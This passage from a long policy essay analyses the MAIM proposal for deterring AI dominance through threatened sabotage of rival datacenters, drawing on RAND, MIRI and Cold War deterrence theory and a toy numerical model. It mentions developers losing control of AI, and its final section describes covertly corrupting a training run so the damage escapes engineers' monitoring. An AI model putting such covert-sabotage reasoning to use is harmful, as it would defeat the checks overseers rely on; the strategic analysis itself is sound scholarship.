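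The RAND researchers Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash also think war unlikely. In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they worked through three scenarios for preventive military action and found an attack more likely from a state protecting a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly describe the second kind of attack, in which fearful states disable the leader's project. But a leader that already has AGI may have better tools for sabotage than its rivals and a strong reason to use them before anyone catches up. By then the vulnerability may no longer be mutual. MAIM is meant to stop the contest before that stage, so it depends on states acting in time.

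### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium, which is roughly the opposite of what MAIM's supporters recommend. The United States and China would formally commit not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, and would work together against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Each would also gather as much intelligence as it could on the other's programs and on accidents and misuse, so that it could trace attacks and would be harder to surprise.

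The United States would keep investing in AI, because a country that has not fallen far behind has less reason to act desperately. Most of the effort would go into resilience. Companies and the government would hide, disperse, harden and duplicate parts of the AI industry so that no first strike could cripple it. The country as a whole would improve its computer security, protect its infrastructure and prepare to keep operating during disruptions. Mazarr wants an attacker to know that the victim could still retaliate, as the superpowers knew during the Cold War.

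This rests on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. An AI might transform software long before it could do much for biology or strategic decisions, and a discovery would still need testing and factories. There would then be no single moment at which either country could impose its will on the other, and small shifts in power give a declining state little reason to go to war. Mazarr also reports that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect a sudden, profound disadvantage.

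But Mazarr disagrees with Hendrycks and Khoja most about this forecast. If an intelligence recursion compressed ten years of research into one, the gradual shift he relies on could become sudden. Mazarr accepts that a single decisive threshold would change how leaders behave, but he believes his strategy could cope with that change. His proposed commitments not to pre-empt also face the commitment problem, because a government that felt its survival was at risk would have strong reason to break them. He acknowledges that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, and treats the promises as a base for further measures.

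Mueller developed the case for resilience with David Frelinger, also of RAND, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and responding afterwards, without having to fire first. Frelinger and Mueller apply this idea to the race for AGI. They propose making the American AI ecosystem harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and to leave leaders with as many options as possible afterwards. It does not try to win the race or slow it.

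The two halves of AGI Rideout address different parts of the commitment problem. A more resilient AI industry lowers an attacker's chance of success, so sabotage becomes less tempting. Countermeasures against AI-enabled weapons reduce the advantage a rival gains by reaching AGI first, so losing the race is less dangerous. A government that could withstand both an attack and losing the race would have little need to strike early.

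Its rival may not feel as secure. If the United States protected its projects and China had no way to withstand American superintelligence, China would still want to stop them but would no longer have an easy way to do so. It might also attack before the protection was complete. Both sides will feel secure only if both can become resilient, and American planning can make only the United States resilient.

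Mueller argues that most protective measures alarm rivals less than weapons do, because dispersing a datacenter gives its owner little new power to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a rival would see a fortified datacenter as evidence of a bid for dominance. Both interpretations seem possible. Duplicate power supplies and better computer security are ordinary precautions for any valuable business, while a secret bunker built for a single training run would be much harder to explain as one.

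Mueller acknowledges that vulnerability can reassure a rival, and cites Hendrycks and colleagues for the idea of deliberately leaving American AI infrastructure exposed. But no state can maximize both protection and vulnerability. He thinks deliberate exposure would be difficult for the United States anyway, because its AI industry is large, partly redundant and mostly in private hands. Private ownership also hinders resilience, because companies may refuse to pay for precautions that make them less efficient. He also advises a country that is ahead not to oversell AGI's military potential to a nervous rival, although companies seeking investment have strong reasons to oversell it.

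### The claim of self-defense

Hendrycks and Khoja defend the threat of sabotage as a proportionate response to a bid for total dominance, a bid they say may even be an act of war. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of coercion, because a threat can be coercive and still be justified, and few people would expect a government to do nothing while another acquired the power to destroy it. The commitment problem also supports their claim that MAIM did not create the temptation to attack, since the problem arises from the shift in power and would exist without the doctrine.

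Two governments can still end up at war when each sincerely believes it is defending itself. In Fearon's and Powell's accounts, the declining state is often acting defensively when it attacks. The rising state can also claim self-defense, because it may be pursuing superintelligence out of fear that its rival will get there first.

The reply also depends on the target really making a bid for total power. The state planning the sabotage would have to judge this for itself, usually from incomplete evidence. Mueller notes that a pre-emptive war may be legal, but a preventive one usually is not. A government that destroyed a datacenter months before its rival could use the model being trained there would struggle to show that an attack was imminent.

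A right of self-defense also doesn't assure the target that it will be safe if it stops. A state that abandons an intelligence recursion needs to believe that its rivals will then leave its other AI work alone. Those rivals would still have their planted insiders and their access to its networks, and they might be tempted to use them against an ordinary commercial competitor. They cannot easily commit to holding back, so the commitment problem applies to the threatening states as well as the target.

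Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who wrote another chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests a partial remedy. He accepts threats of force in extreme cases, but only to enforce well-defined safety and security standards that a state has violated. He would increase the penalties in steps, starting with measures such as cutting off access to chips, and specify in advance what triggers each one. A developer would then know what it had to give up and what it could keep, and a coalition of states would back the threat. MAIM's supporters also want clear limits and inspections eventually, but they would rely on the threat of sabotage before those exist, when a government is most likely to mistake a rival's ordinary research for a bid for dominance.

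## The case that threats of sabotage will not deter

The RAND critics mainly fear that governments would act on the threat of sabotage. Other analysts think the threat is too weak to change a determined government's plans. They expect such a government to accept some damage to its datacenters, repair it and keep building.

### Seven conditions for deterrence

David Abecassis works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development. His essay, MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), applies general deterrence theory to the proposal. He lists seven conditions for success:

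1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The threatening state can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. Its ability to carry out the threat is credible.
5. Its willingness to do so is credible.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival stands to gain.
7. The rival's leaders respond to costs and benefits.

Abecassis thinks MAIM is weakest on red lines. He doubts that rivals could respond to an intelligence recursion in time. He also argues that a government watching for earlier signs would have to judge, from abroad, gradual improvements that even the developers struggle to predict. It would also struggle to define what it was forbidding, because a model trained to excel at ordinary programming will probably be better at AI research too. A clear line would therefore have to rule out much of the progress that Hendrycks and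 colleagues want to allow.

Abecassis also thinks that demanding inspections under threat of sabotage is circular, because a state cannot threaten to punish a violation that it could detect only with the inspections. It could instead threaten targets it can see, such as ordinary AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, until the rival opened its datacenters, but the rival would have reason to resist such blackmail. The circularity is less of a problem if spies can already see a good deal, as Hendrycks believes.

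In judging whether a threat of sabotage is credible, Abecassis doubts a state's ability to stop a rival's project more than its willingness to try. Willingness becomes a problem with missile strikes, which do serious diplomatic damage and risk war. He allows that a state could prove its resolve by escalating one step at a time.

He thinks a cautious leader who expected to lose a huge investment might hold back even if the gamble looked favorable on paper. But he also thinks fear of coming second could push the same leader to take risks, and that a government might let private companies race ahead because it worried that any intervention would spoil its chance of winning.

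### Sabotage that only delays

Abecassis mainly objects that sabotage would slow an AI project without stopping it. Developers can restart from a checkpoint, and an attack is unlikely to reach all of a rival's chips. In two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other covertly, and both projects continued more slowly. Abecassis had yet to see espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development in such an exercise. He admits that the sample is limited, and the outcome of any exercise depends on what its designers assume sabotage can do.

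A government that expects to dominate if it wins and to be subjugated if it loses has little reason to give up its project because sabotage would delay it by a year. To change its mind, a rival would have to threaten harm beyond the loss of the project, such as general hostilities or attacks on assets unrelated to AI. MAIM would then depend on threats of punishment, which strategists often consider less stable and more likely to escalate than a credible threat of denial. If Abecassis is right, only the threats at the top of the escalation ladder would deter a highly motivated state.

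He may underrate the value of delay in a close race. If the leader is six months ahead, sabotage that delays it by six months removes its lead and perhaps its chance of dominance. But this works only if the follower's project is undamaged, and in the exercises both sides slowed down. Delay also does little to reduce the risk that a developer loses control of its system, unless someone uses the extra time to make the system safer.

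### Earlier red lines

Abecassis would draw the red line earlier, at either advanced chip fabrication or the concentration of computing in datacenters, both of which frontier AI needs. Governments can monitor factories and large buildings more easily than a model's abilities. They would also prevent advanced AI altogether instead of trying to interrupt it at the last moment. He accepts that people would wait longer for some of AI's other benefits. The idea resembles a 2023 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who wrote that countries in an international moratorium should be willing to bomb a datacenter that violated it.

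In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Abecassis's colleagues Barnett and Scher use the idea of breakout time, the time a state needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Its rivals must detect the violation and respond within that time. A state that already had the chips and an AI able to automate research might break out very quickly, while one that first had to build a chip plant would take much longer. Barnett and Scher suggest that countries could lengthen breakout times by dismantling datacenters and chip plants, as the naval powers destroyed warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. They also ask whether states could keep up repeated sabotage. The threat might fade as each side strengthened its defenses and used up its known methods of attack.

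An earlier red line, such as a ban on large concentrations of chips, would be easier to monitor than a ban on intelligence recursions. But states would find it harder to accept, because it would take away much of their AI industry. A strict limit would also require the United States to dismantle datacenters that companies already run. Barnett and Scher recognize that with closer monitoring and less AI infrastructure, the arrangement would begin to resemble the international system for halting AI that they favor. Sabotage would then mainly enforce an agreement that governments had already found reasons to make.

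### Deterring the saboteur

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state threatened with sabotage could deter it by threatening to retaliate. Chinese leaders planning a cyberattack on an American project would have to consider that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons, an option the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review held open. A missile strike on a datacenter would be even more dangerous. Chinese leaders might therefore accept the risk of American dominance rather than risk nuclear war.

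Suppose Chinese leaders consider American dominance and nuclear war equally bad. An attack that would lower the chance of dominance from 50 to 40 percent is then worth making only if it raises the chance of nuclear war by less than 10 percentage points. An attack that was certain to prevent dominance could justify an increase of up to 50 points. Doubts about whether sabotage works therefore also make it harder to believe that anyone would order it.

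Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative to MAIM in which the United States would commit in advance to massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, harden those projects, and hide their progress so that China could not judge when or where to strike. This would preserve the chance of a decisive American victory, which they think the United States may not want to give up. They call the strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm coordination on red lines and escalation.

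Their strategy has the same weakness they find in MAIM. A threat of massive retaliation is believable if missiles hit American soil, but much less so if a training run fails and engineers suspect tampering. American leaders would have to risk nuclear war over a few lost months, perhaps without being sure who was responsible. China could therefore continue quiet sabotage while avoiding the most destructive attacks. Together with Abecassis's argument, this is a serious problem for MAIM. The attacks a state can credibly threaten may only delay its rival, and any attack that might stop the rival is dangerous enough that the rival can deter it by credibly threatening to retaliate.

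A supporter of MAIM, commenting under the article, counts theft as another kind of maiming attack. If the danger lies in the gap between two countries' AI, stealing the leader's model weights narrows the gap without destroying anything. Theft would also put a dangerous model in the hands of two governments instead of one.

### One estimate of the odds

In December 2025, Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, reviewed the debate and put numbers on it. For simplicity, he assumed that the United States leads in AI and that China is the potential saboteur. He divided the argument into three premises:

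| Premise | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| If both are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

Delaney multiplies the three probabilities, 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, and concludes that such dynamics have roughly a 25 percent chance of slowing AI development by at least six months.

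He expects Chinese leaders to grow more aware of AI's power, but thinks they may find forecasts of total dominance hard to believe. Protecting their sovereignty would give them a strong reason to act, though sabotage on American soil would break with established norms. China's long-range missiles seem unable to deliver a strike that Washington would know was non-nuclear. He thinks the American public would care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance, but officials might assume China was bluffing, because it has issued many "final warnings" that led to little action.

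Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each is estimated as if the premises above it were true. Delaney calls the premises largely independent, but they do not need to be. Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate, so the 60 percent for Chinese action must already include a guess about the American response.

The answer also depends on what counts as success. Delaney's 25 percent is the chance that sabotage causes a six-month delay and the United States then backs down. Because he includes the delay in the premise about Chinese action, his numbers imply at least a 42 percent chance of such a delay, whether or not the United States backs down. If the threat alone persuaded Washington not to race, deterrence would have worked, but the premise about Chinese sabotage would be false because China would have no need to attack. Delaney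 recognizes this possibility but leaves it out of his calculation. He also leaves out Russia, which he thinks may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects because it cannot otherwise compete.

These probabilities are one analyst's judgments. Lowering each by ten points reduces the result to 15 percent, and raising each by ten points increases it to 39 percent. A reader who commented on the review estimated about 60 percent for milder forms of sabotage and 17 percent for extreme ones. He expected a few years of persistent, low-level cyberattacks, with both countries still making progress.

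### Official thinking in Washington and Beijing

Abecassis asks why, apart from export controls, governments are not already using threats or sabotage to stop rivals' AI. Perhaps they do not think in MAIM's terms. Mazarr judged in early 2026 that neither the United States nor China seemed to, and that American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there. In November 2024, before MAIM was proposed, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). This official body was proposing an open race with little apparent fear of sabotage. Even *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the people who proposed MAIM, predicted that it would become the default only as nations recognized the possibility.

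There is little sign that Chinese officials or analysts have responded to MAIM by name, but this is weak evidence of indifference, since much of the Chinese debate never reaches foreign readers. Two months before MAIM appeared, the official newspaper of China's armed forces published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), which touched on similar questions. Rong and Hu belong to China's National Defense University, and Hu was the chief designer of the military's first large computer wargaming system. They warned that AGI could favor attackers so strongly that striking first became the best defense, which would increase the risk of war. But they discussed AGI as a weapon and did not propose attacking the datacenters that might produce it. According to the article's translator, it had no visible follow-up, and Chinese military writing turned to practical questions such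 as how to use existing models.

Observers also disagree about how much Beijing fears American superintelligence. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on a Politburo study session saw a growing belief in China that the United States meant to race to AGI for a decisive advantage. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that the Chinese leadership considers AGI attainable and necessary. The translator of Rong and Hu's article objects that the Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, and that much of the Jamestown evidence fits that meaning better. In *China’s AI Strategy*, Di expects the American "AI bubble" to burst. A government that agreed with him would have little reason to risk a war to stop American companies.

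ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes China's five-year plan of March 2026, which calls for exploring paths to AGI alongside models for particular industries. It also quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who doubted in December 2025 that Beijing took AGI very seriously. He feared that if Beijing changed its mind late, it would have to sacrifice more to respond, and the results could be dangerous.

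Some Chinese researchers take the danger of losing control of AI seriously. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the scientist Yi Zeng as saying that there is no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk. This resembles one of the two fears behind MAIM, but the policy experts who discuss shared dangers mostly recommend cooperation. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI in May 2026, AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collected several experts' views. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University proposed joint exercises and ways to communicate about AI incidents, and warned that a government could mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted agreed red lines for AI in nuclear command. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University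 said that China would not accept risk-assessment rules defined unilaterally by the United States. China would surely object more strongly if the rules came with a threat of sabotage. None of the views collected there mentioned MAIM.

The American account of the talks was narrower. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, which is a different problem from a rival government's bid for dominance. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, September 2026) still argued for practical cooperation alongside competition.

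Public statements may not reveal what intelligence agencies are planning, but a secret plan cannot deter a rival that does not suspect it exists.

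## Comparison with assured retaliation and with disarming strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues modeled MAIM on the nuclear standoff, in which vulnerability helped keep the peace. Cold War strategists thought it safest for each side's cities to be vulnerable and its weapons protected. Whether an exposed datacenter is reassuring or dangerous therefore depends partly on whether it is more like a city or a missile silo.

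### Exposed cities and protected weapons

Albert Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) disputes the view that all-out war had become almost impossible because both superpowers had nuclear weapons. It argues that a surprise attack might destroy the forces meant to retaliate. Many statesmen held the opposing view in the 1950s, and the paper counts Winston Churchill, Raymond Aron and Henry Kissinger among those who did.

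Schelling worked out which weapons made such an attack more tempting. A country whose missiles can hit only cities has no reason to fire first, because the enemy's forces would survive and retaliate. Missiles accurate enough to destroy other missiles are most useful before the enemy launches, so their owner has a reason to fire early and the enemy has a reason to fire even earlier. Schelling called weapons that can hurt only people "profoundly defensive," although they would kill the most people.

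Schelling judged defenses by the same standard. An air defense with an even chance of saving Chicago from a very large bomb would give its residents little comfort. But a defense that reliably saved a large fraction of America's bombers would leave enough of them to make an attack ruinous for the Soviet Union. Schelling even thought that the United States should search hard for a way to detect Soviet missile submarines while hoping that none existed, because Soviet leaders who knew their submarines were safe would have less reason to fire in a panic.

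A shield over cities can therefore be more dangerous than it looks. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and one side builds a shield that stops 90 percent of incoming warheads. If the enemy fires everything, 100 warheads get through. If the shield's owner strikes first and destroys 900 warheads on the ground, the enemy can fire only 100, and 10 get through. The shield is a poor defense against a full attack but a good one against the remains of an arsenal, so it rewards whoever strikes first. The enemy must then build more missiles or be ready to launch them sooner.

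Hendrycks and colleagues describe the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as the superpowers' answer to this problem, because it kept both sides vulnerable to retaliation. The United States later withdrew. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, writes that the withdrawal and American missile defenses seem to have encouraged Russia to develop weapons that no missile shield can stop, such as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that steers itself over long distances.

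The Cold War rule assumed that states could protect their weapons if they tried. Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that this is becoming harder, and they summarize their evidence in International Security's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. In 1985 a warhead fired from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo, so one warhead aimed at each of 200 silos would have left about 182 standing. By 2017 the chance was about 90 percent, and the same attack would have left about 20. Better sensors also make mobile missiles easier to find than they were in the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition struggled to locate Iraq's.

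Lieber and Press conclude that the United States should improve its ability to destroy enemy arsenals and avoid shrinking its own. They accept that this could set off arms races, but expect such races anyway because conventional war depends on the same sensors and precise weapons. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), an exchange of letters about their article, Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that the article gave no valid technical basis for doubting the safety of American missile submarines. This gap is important because submarines are the hardest part of an arsenal to find.

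### Hostage, weapon or weapons factory

Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* distinguishes taking what you want from making someone give it to you. A threat to hurt people can make someone give it to you, but only if the victim expects the harm and can avoid it by giving way. An exposed city serves as a hostage, so it is useful to the side threatening it only while it is unharmed.

A datacenter is like a hostage in that it is expensive, exposed, and painful for its owner to lose, but it is a less valuable hostage than a city. Exposure reassures rivals only if they believe they could punish misbehavior severely enough to prevent it, and losing a datacenter is a much smaller punishment than losing a city. Mueller points out in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that a few nuclear warheads can do enormous damage, which may make nuclear vulnerability unique. The main purpose of a maiming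 attack is also to wreck the project so that nobody can finish it, rather than to punish its owner, which is closer to taking something by force than to holding a hostage.

A datacenter is more like a weapon if armed forces depend on the AI it runs, for example to find targets or direct cyberattacks. Weapons vulnerable to attack are dangerous because their owner may use them to avoid losing them. The temptation is weaker for a model still in training because it is not yet ready to use. Its developer can speed up training or deploy the unfinished model, but cannot save the project by attacking first.

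During a training run, a datacenter is most like a weapons factory. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development. A state that wants to prevent weapons from being made must attack the factory before it produces them. Likewise, bombing a datacenter achieves much less once copies of the finished model's weights are stored elsewhere.

Each comparison leads to different advice about protecting datacenters. If a datacenter is like a hostage, a bunker around it resembles a missile shield over a city, and the reasoning behind the 1972 treaty counts against building one. If it is like a weapon, protecting it should calm both sides. It is unclear how the Cold War rule applies to a factory, because destroying one neither kills a population nor removes the owner's ability to retaliate. Supporters of MAIM treat datacenters as hostages when they oppose hardening and as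 factories when they explain why states would attack. A large campus may also fit all three comparisons at once, if it trains a frontier model, serves customers and runs military software.

A disarming strike is tempting because the victim can no longer hit back. Sabotage lacks that advantage, because a government that loses a training run still has its missiles, submarines and cyber units. The attacker therefore has to face an angry rival whose forces are intact, while the victim has no need to launch its missiles to avoid losing them. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that MAIM does not replace mutual assured destruction, and describe it as an additional shared vulnerability.

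The exception is a state whose missile forces or hackers depend on the same computers as its AI project. An attack meant only to stop a training run could then disable part of that state's ability to retaliate, and its leaders might reasonably take it for the start of a disarming strike.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling (1958) asks in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether two rational governments could frighten each other into a war neither wanted. In the version printed in *The Strategy of Conflict*, he imagines a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

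Schelling tested the idea with a small model. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, and a war that both sides start together is worth 0 to each. Let *q* be the known chance that the other side attacks without good reason, through error or irrationality. Waiting is then worth (1 − *q*) − 0.5*q* and attacking is worth 0.5(1 − *q*), so attacking is better only if *q* is above 0.5.

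In this model, both sides stay calm if *q* is below 0.5 for both, because each can see that the other has no reason to strike. If *q* is even slightly above 0.5 for either side, both attack at once, without fear building up step by step.

When governments depend on imperfect warning systems, however, one side's fear can increase the other's. A government that becomes more worried may demand less evidence before it responds. This makes it less likely to miss a real attack, but more likely to mistake a seagull for an attacking plane. Its rival, now at greater risk of being attacked by mistake, may then lower its own standard of evidence. Schelling concluded that a state can gain by making it harder for itself to achieve surprise, or by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault, where if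 one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

This fear arises only if striking first protects the attacker, and sabotage often would not. If the United States disabled China's largest training run, Chinese hackers could still disable an American one the next day. Rehman and colleagues' warning of a "hair-trigger" balance therefore seems overstated when only datacenters are at risk. The commitment problem would still give a government a reason to act before its rival became too strong, but that pressure would operate over months rather than minutes.

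The danger is greater if the hackers who would retaliate need an AI system that runs in the datacenter under attack, because striking first would then weaken the reply, as in a nuclear first strike. Governments could reduce this risk by keeping the computers used by their missile forces and cyber units away from the sites where companies train frontier models. By Schelling's reasoning, a rival should welcome that separation because it would make a panicked response less likely.

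### A numerical illustration

A simple model shows how the three views of MAIM fit together. All its numbers are invented. One state, the builder, is developing superintelligence, and a rival must decide whether to sabotage the project. The model uses five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that sabotage stops the project.
- *L* is the rival's loss if the project succeeds.
- *c* is the rival's cost of attacking, including any retaliation.
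- *G* is the builder's gain if the project succeeds.
- *k* is the damage the builder suffers when attacked.

An attack reduces the rival's expected loss by *pL*, so the rival attacks if *pL* is greater than *c*. Halting is worth 0 to the builder, so a builder that expects an attack continues only if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *k*.

Suppose *L* and *G* are both 100, *c* is 30 and *k* is 10. The rival then attacks if *p* is above 0.3, and the builder halts if *p* is above 0.9.

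| Chance that sabotage works | What the rival does | What the builder does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Does not attack | Continues | No credible threat |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | Attacks | Continues | Attack without deterrence |
| Above 0.9 | Would attack | Halts | Deterrence |

If *p* is 0.2, the rival would give up 30 to reduce its expected loss by 20, so it does nothing. If *p* is 0.6, it would give up 30 to reduce its expected loss by 60, so it attacks. The builder still expects 40 from the project, minus 10 in damage, so it carries on. If *p* is 0.95, the builder can expect only 5 from the project, which is less than the 10 in damage, so it halts and the rival has nothing to attack.

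Hendrycks and colleagues describe a world in which *p* is above 0.9. Rehman and colleagues fear the middle range, where sabotage works well enough to be worth trying but not well enough to make the builder stop. The critics who think the threat is too weak mostly describe the bottom range, for different reasons. Abecassis doubts that sabotage would stop a project, which means *p* is low. Wildeford and Delaney emphasize retaliation, which makes *c* high. The tabletop exercises that Abecassis cites fit the middle range better, because both sides sabotaged each other and both continued.

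The three camps could therefore agree about how states reason and still disagree about MAIM because they estimate *p* and *c* differently. In the model, better sabotage does not always make peace more likely. Raising *p* from 0.2 to 0.6 leads to an attack, but raising it further to 0.95 prevents one. A state that starts with weak cyberweapons and steadily improves them must pass through the dangerous range before reaching the stable one. The real value of *p* depends on how well developers can recover from sabotage, and hardening or dispersal could lower it over time.

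A rival might try to deter the builder by threatening a more destructive attack, but such an attack would also give the builder a stronger reason to retaliate, so raising *k* tends to raise *c*. The next table compares different kinds of attack, with *L* and *G* kept at 100.

| Kind of attack | *c* | *k* | Attack without deterrence | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet tampering | 5 | 5 | *p* from 0.05 to 0.95 | *p* above 0.95 |
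| The original example | 30 | 10 | *p* from 0.3 to 0.9 | *p* above 0.9 |
| Missile strike | 60 | 40 | Never | *p* above 0.6 |
| Missile strike with a high risk of nuclear war | 90 | 40 | Never | *p* above 0.9 |

Quiet tampering is the form of attack used under the widest range of conditions. The attacker loses so little by trying that even a small chance of success justifies it, and the damage is so minor that the builder rarely stops building. This is awkward for supporters of MAIM, who recommend quiet methods because they are less likely to start a war. They could fairly reply that frequent, minor sabotage is better than a rare missile strike, provided it stays minor.

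The missile strike in the third row eliminates the middle range, because the rival does not attack when *p* is below 0.6 and the builder halts when it is above. In the last row, the builder would halt at 0.6 if it expected an attack, but the rival will not risk one until *p* passes 0.9. The harsher threat therefore deters no better than the original one, and it makes any attack launched through misjudgment far more destructive.

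A datacenter's location also affects *c*. Mueller notes that a state can make its threats of retaliation more credible by placing likely targets near civilians, because an attack on those targets is then more likely to escalate. The remote sites that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend would instead lower *c*.

Some of the model's simplifications favor MAIM. For example, it treats halting as worth 0, although a builder that halts may fear that its rival will build superintelligence instead. If halting is worth −20, the builder continues even if sabotage is certain to succeed, because continuing is worth (1 − *p*) × 100 − 10, which is never less than −10. In general, no value of *p* deters a builder that expects halting to hurt it more than the attack would. To deter the builder, the rival must therefore also convince it that the rival won't build superintelligence either.

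The model also assumes that both governments know *p*. In practice, the builder knows more about its own defenses and the rival knows more about its own weapons, and neither can reveal much without weakening them. If the rival believes *p* is 0.95 and the builder believes it is 0.6, the rival expects its threat to make the builder halt, but the builder carries on and the rival attacks. The model also assumes that sabotage either stops a project for good or fails, that the rival can recognize the project in time, and that the builder knows whom to blame. It includes only one builder, although two states might each be building and sabotaging at once, and it reduces every possible escalation to a single number, *c*.

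Finally, governments don't calculate as consistently as the model requires. Schelling thought that no government has a firm plan for every contingency. A decision made quickly in a crisis may depend on who is in the room, or on whether officials have finished a particular study. A builder might therefore still worry about a rival's threat to attack when *p* is 0.25, even though the model predicts restraint.

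### Nuclear deterrence as a limit on the stakes

The illustration sets *L* at 100, as if a rival's success would be a disaster. Nikita Lalwani, a former technology director at the White House National Security Council, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment think nuclear weapons may keep *L* much lower. They told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025 that a state able to retaliate with nuclear weapons can resist coercion over its most important interests, even by a country with far better AI. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has little power to dictate to Moscow on matters Russian leaders consider vital. Fearon's argument that artificial general intelligence would not overturn the nuclear balance also supports a lower *L*.

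If *L* falls to 50 and the other numbers stay the same, the rival attacks only when *p* is between 0.6 and 0.9. If *L* falls to 25, the rival never attacks, because even certain success would save it less than the 30 it would lose by attacking. There is then no danger of preventive attack, but the builder also has no reason to take the threat of sabotage seriously, so it goes ahead. Confidence in nuclear retaliation therefore weakens both the case for MAIM and the case against it.

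Lalwani and Winter-Levy see three ways AI could defeat nuclear retaliation. A state could find and destroy all of its rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or intercept the missiles in flight.

Destroying all the weapons would require finding every submarine. Radar hardly works through seawater, the oceans are noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. A submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing just one submarine could make victory meaningless. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could also put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no hostile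 navy could hunt them.

Mobile launchers on land are easier to find because AI is good at spotting patterns in large numbers of images, but states can respond cheaply with netting, decoys and faster trucks. Lalwani and Winter-Levy think a cyberattack on command networks may be the most plausible route to a disarming strike, but they and Fearon both stress that nobody could rehearse such an attack on the real target.

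Their argument is stronger for some states than for others. According to International Security's summary of Lieber and Press's work, powerful countries will still be able to protect their arsenals, while weaker ones with small arsenals will struggle. A rival's AI project could therefore threaten North Korea's ability to retaliate long before it threatened Russia's. For a state with few warheads and no quiet submarines, *L* might stay close to 100.

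Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that the danger depends on whether AI improves faster than other states can adapt. A network of sensors across the ocean would take years to build, and rivals would notice it before it was finished. But they might not notice a sudden improvement in how American analysts process the images they already collect. Rivals could then be vulnerable without knowing it, or could suspect a breakthrough that had not happened. Because a government acts on its own estimate of *L*, a false suspicion could lead to an attack as easily as a correct one.

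Nuclear weapons also offer no protection if a developer loses control of its AI, because the threat of retaliation may not deter an uncontrolled system. *L* remains high for a government that fears this outcome most. The builder would suffer too, so its expected gain, *G*, would fall if it recognized the risk. If *G* were 20 instead of 100, the builder in the original example would halt once *p* passed 0.5.

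## Whether sabotage can stop an AI project

Sabotage mostly delays an AI project, and a delay matters more the closer the race is. The length of the delay varies widely with the method of attack, mainly because engineers can copy a model's weights but not the chips that run it.

### Interference with training

An attacker who corrupts a training run destroys the work done since the last good checkpoint, which may be very little if engineers notice at once. If they don't notice for three weeks, they lose three weeks of work plus the time it takes to find the cause. In the worst case, they discover the flaw only at the end of a three-month run and have to repeat all of it.

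In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis thinks developers would probably notice sooner because they track a model's performance closely during training. The saboteur must therefore do enough damage to spoil the model but too little to show up in the measurements. That may still be possible, since engineers can't measure everything and training runs also go wrong without sabotage.

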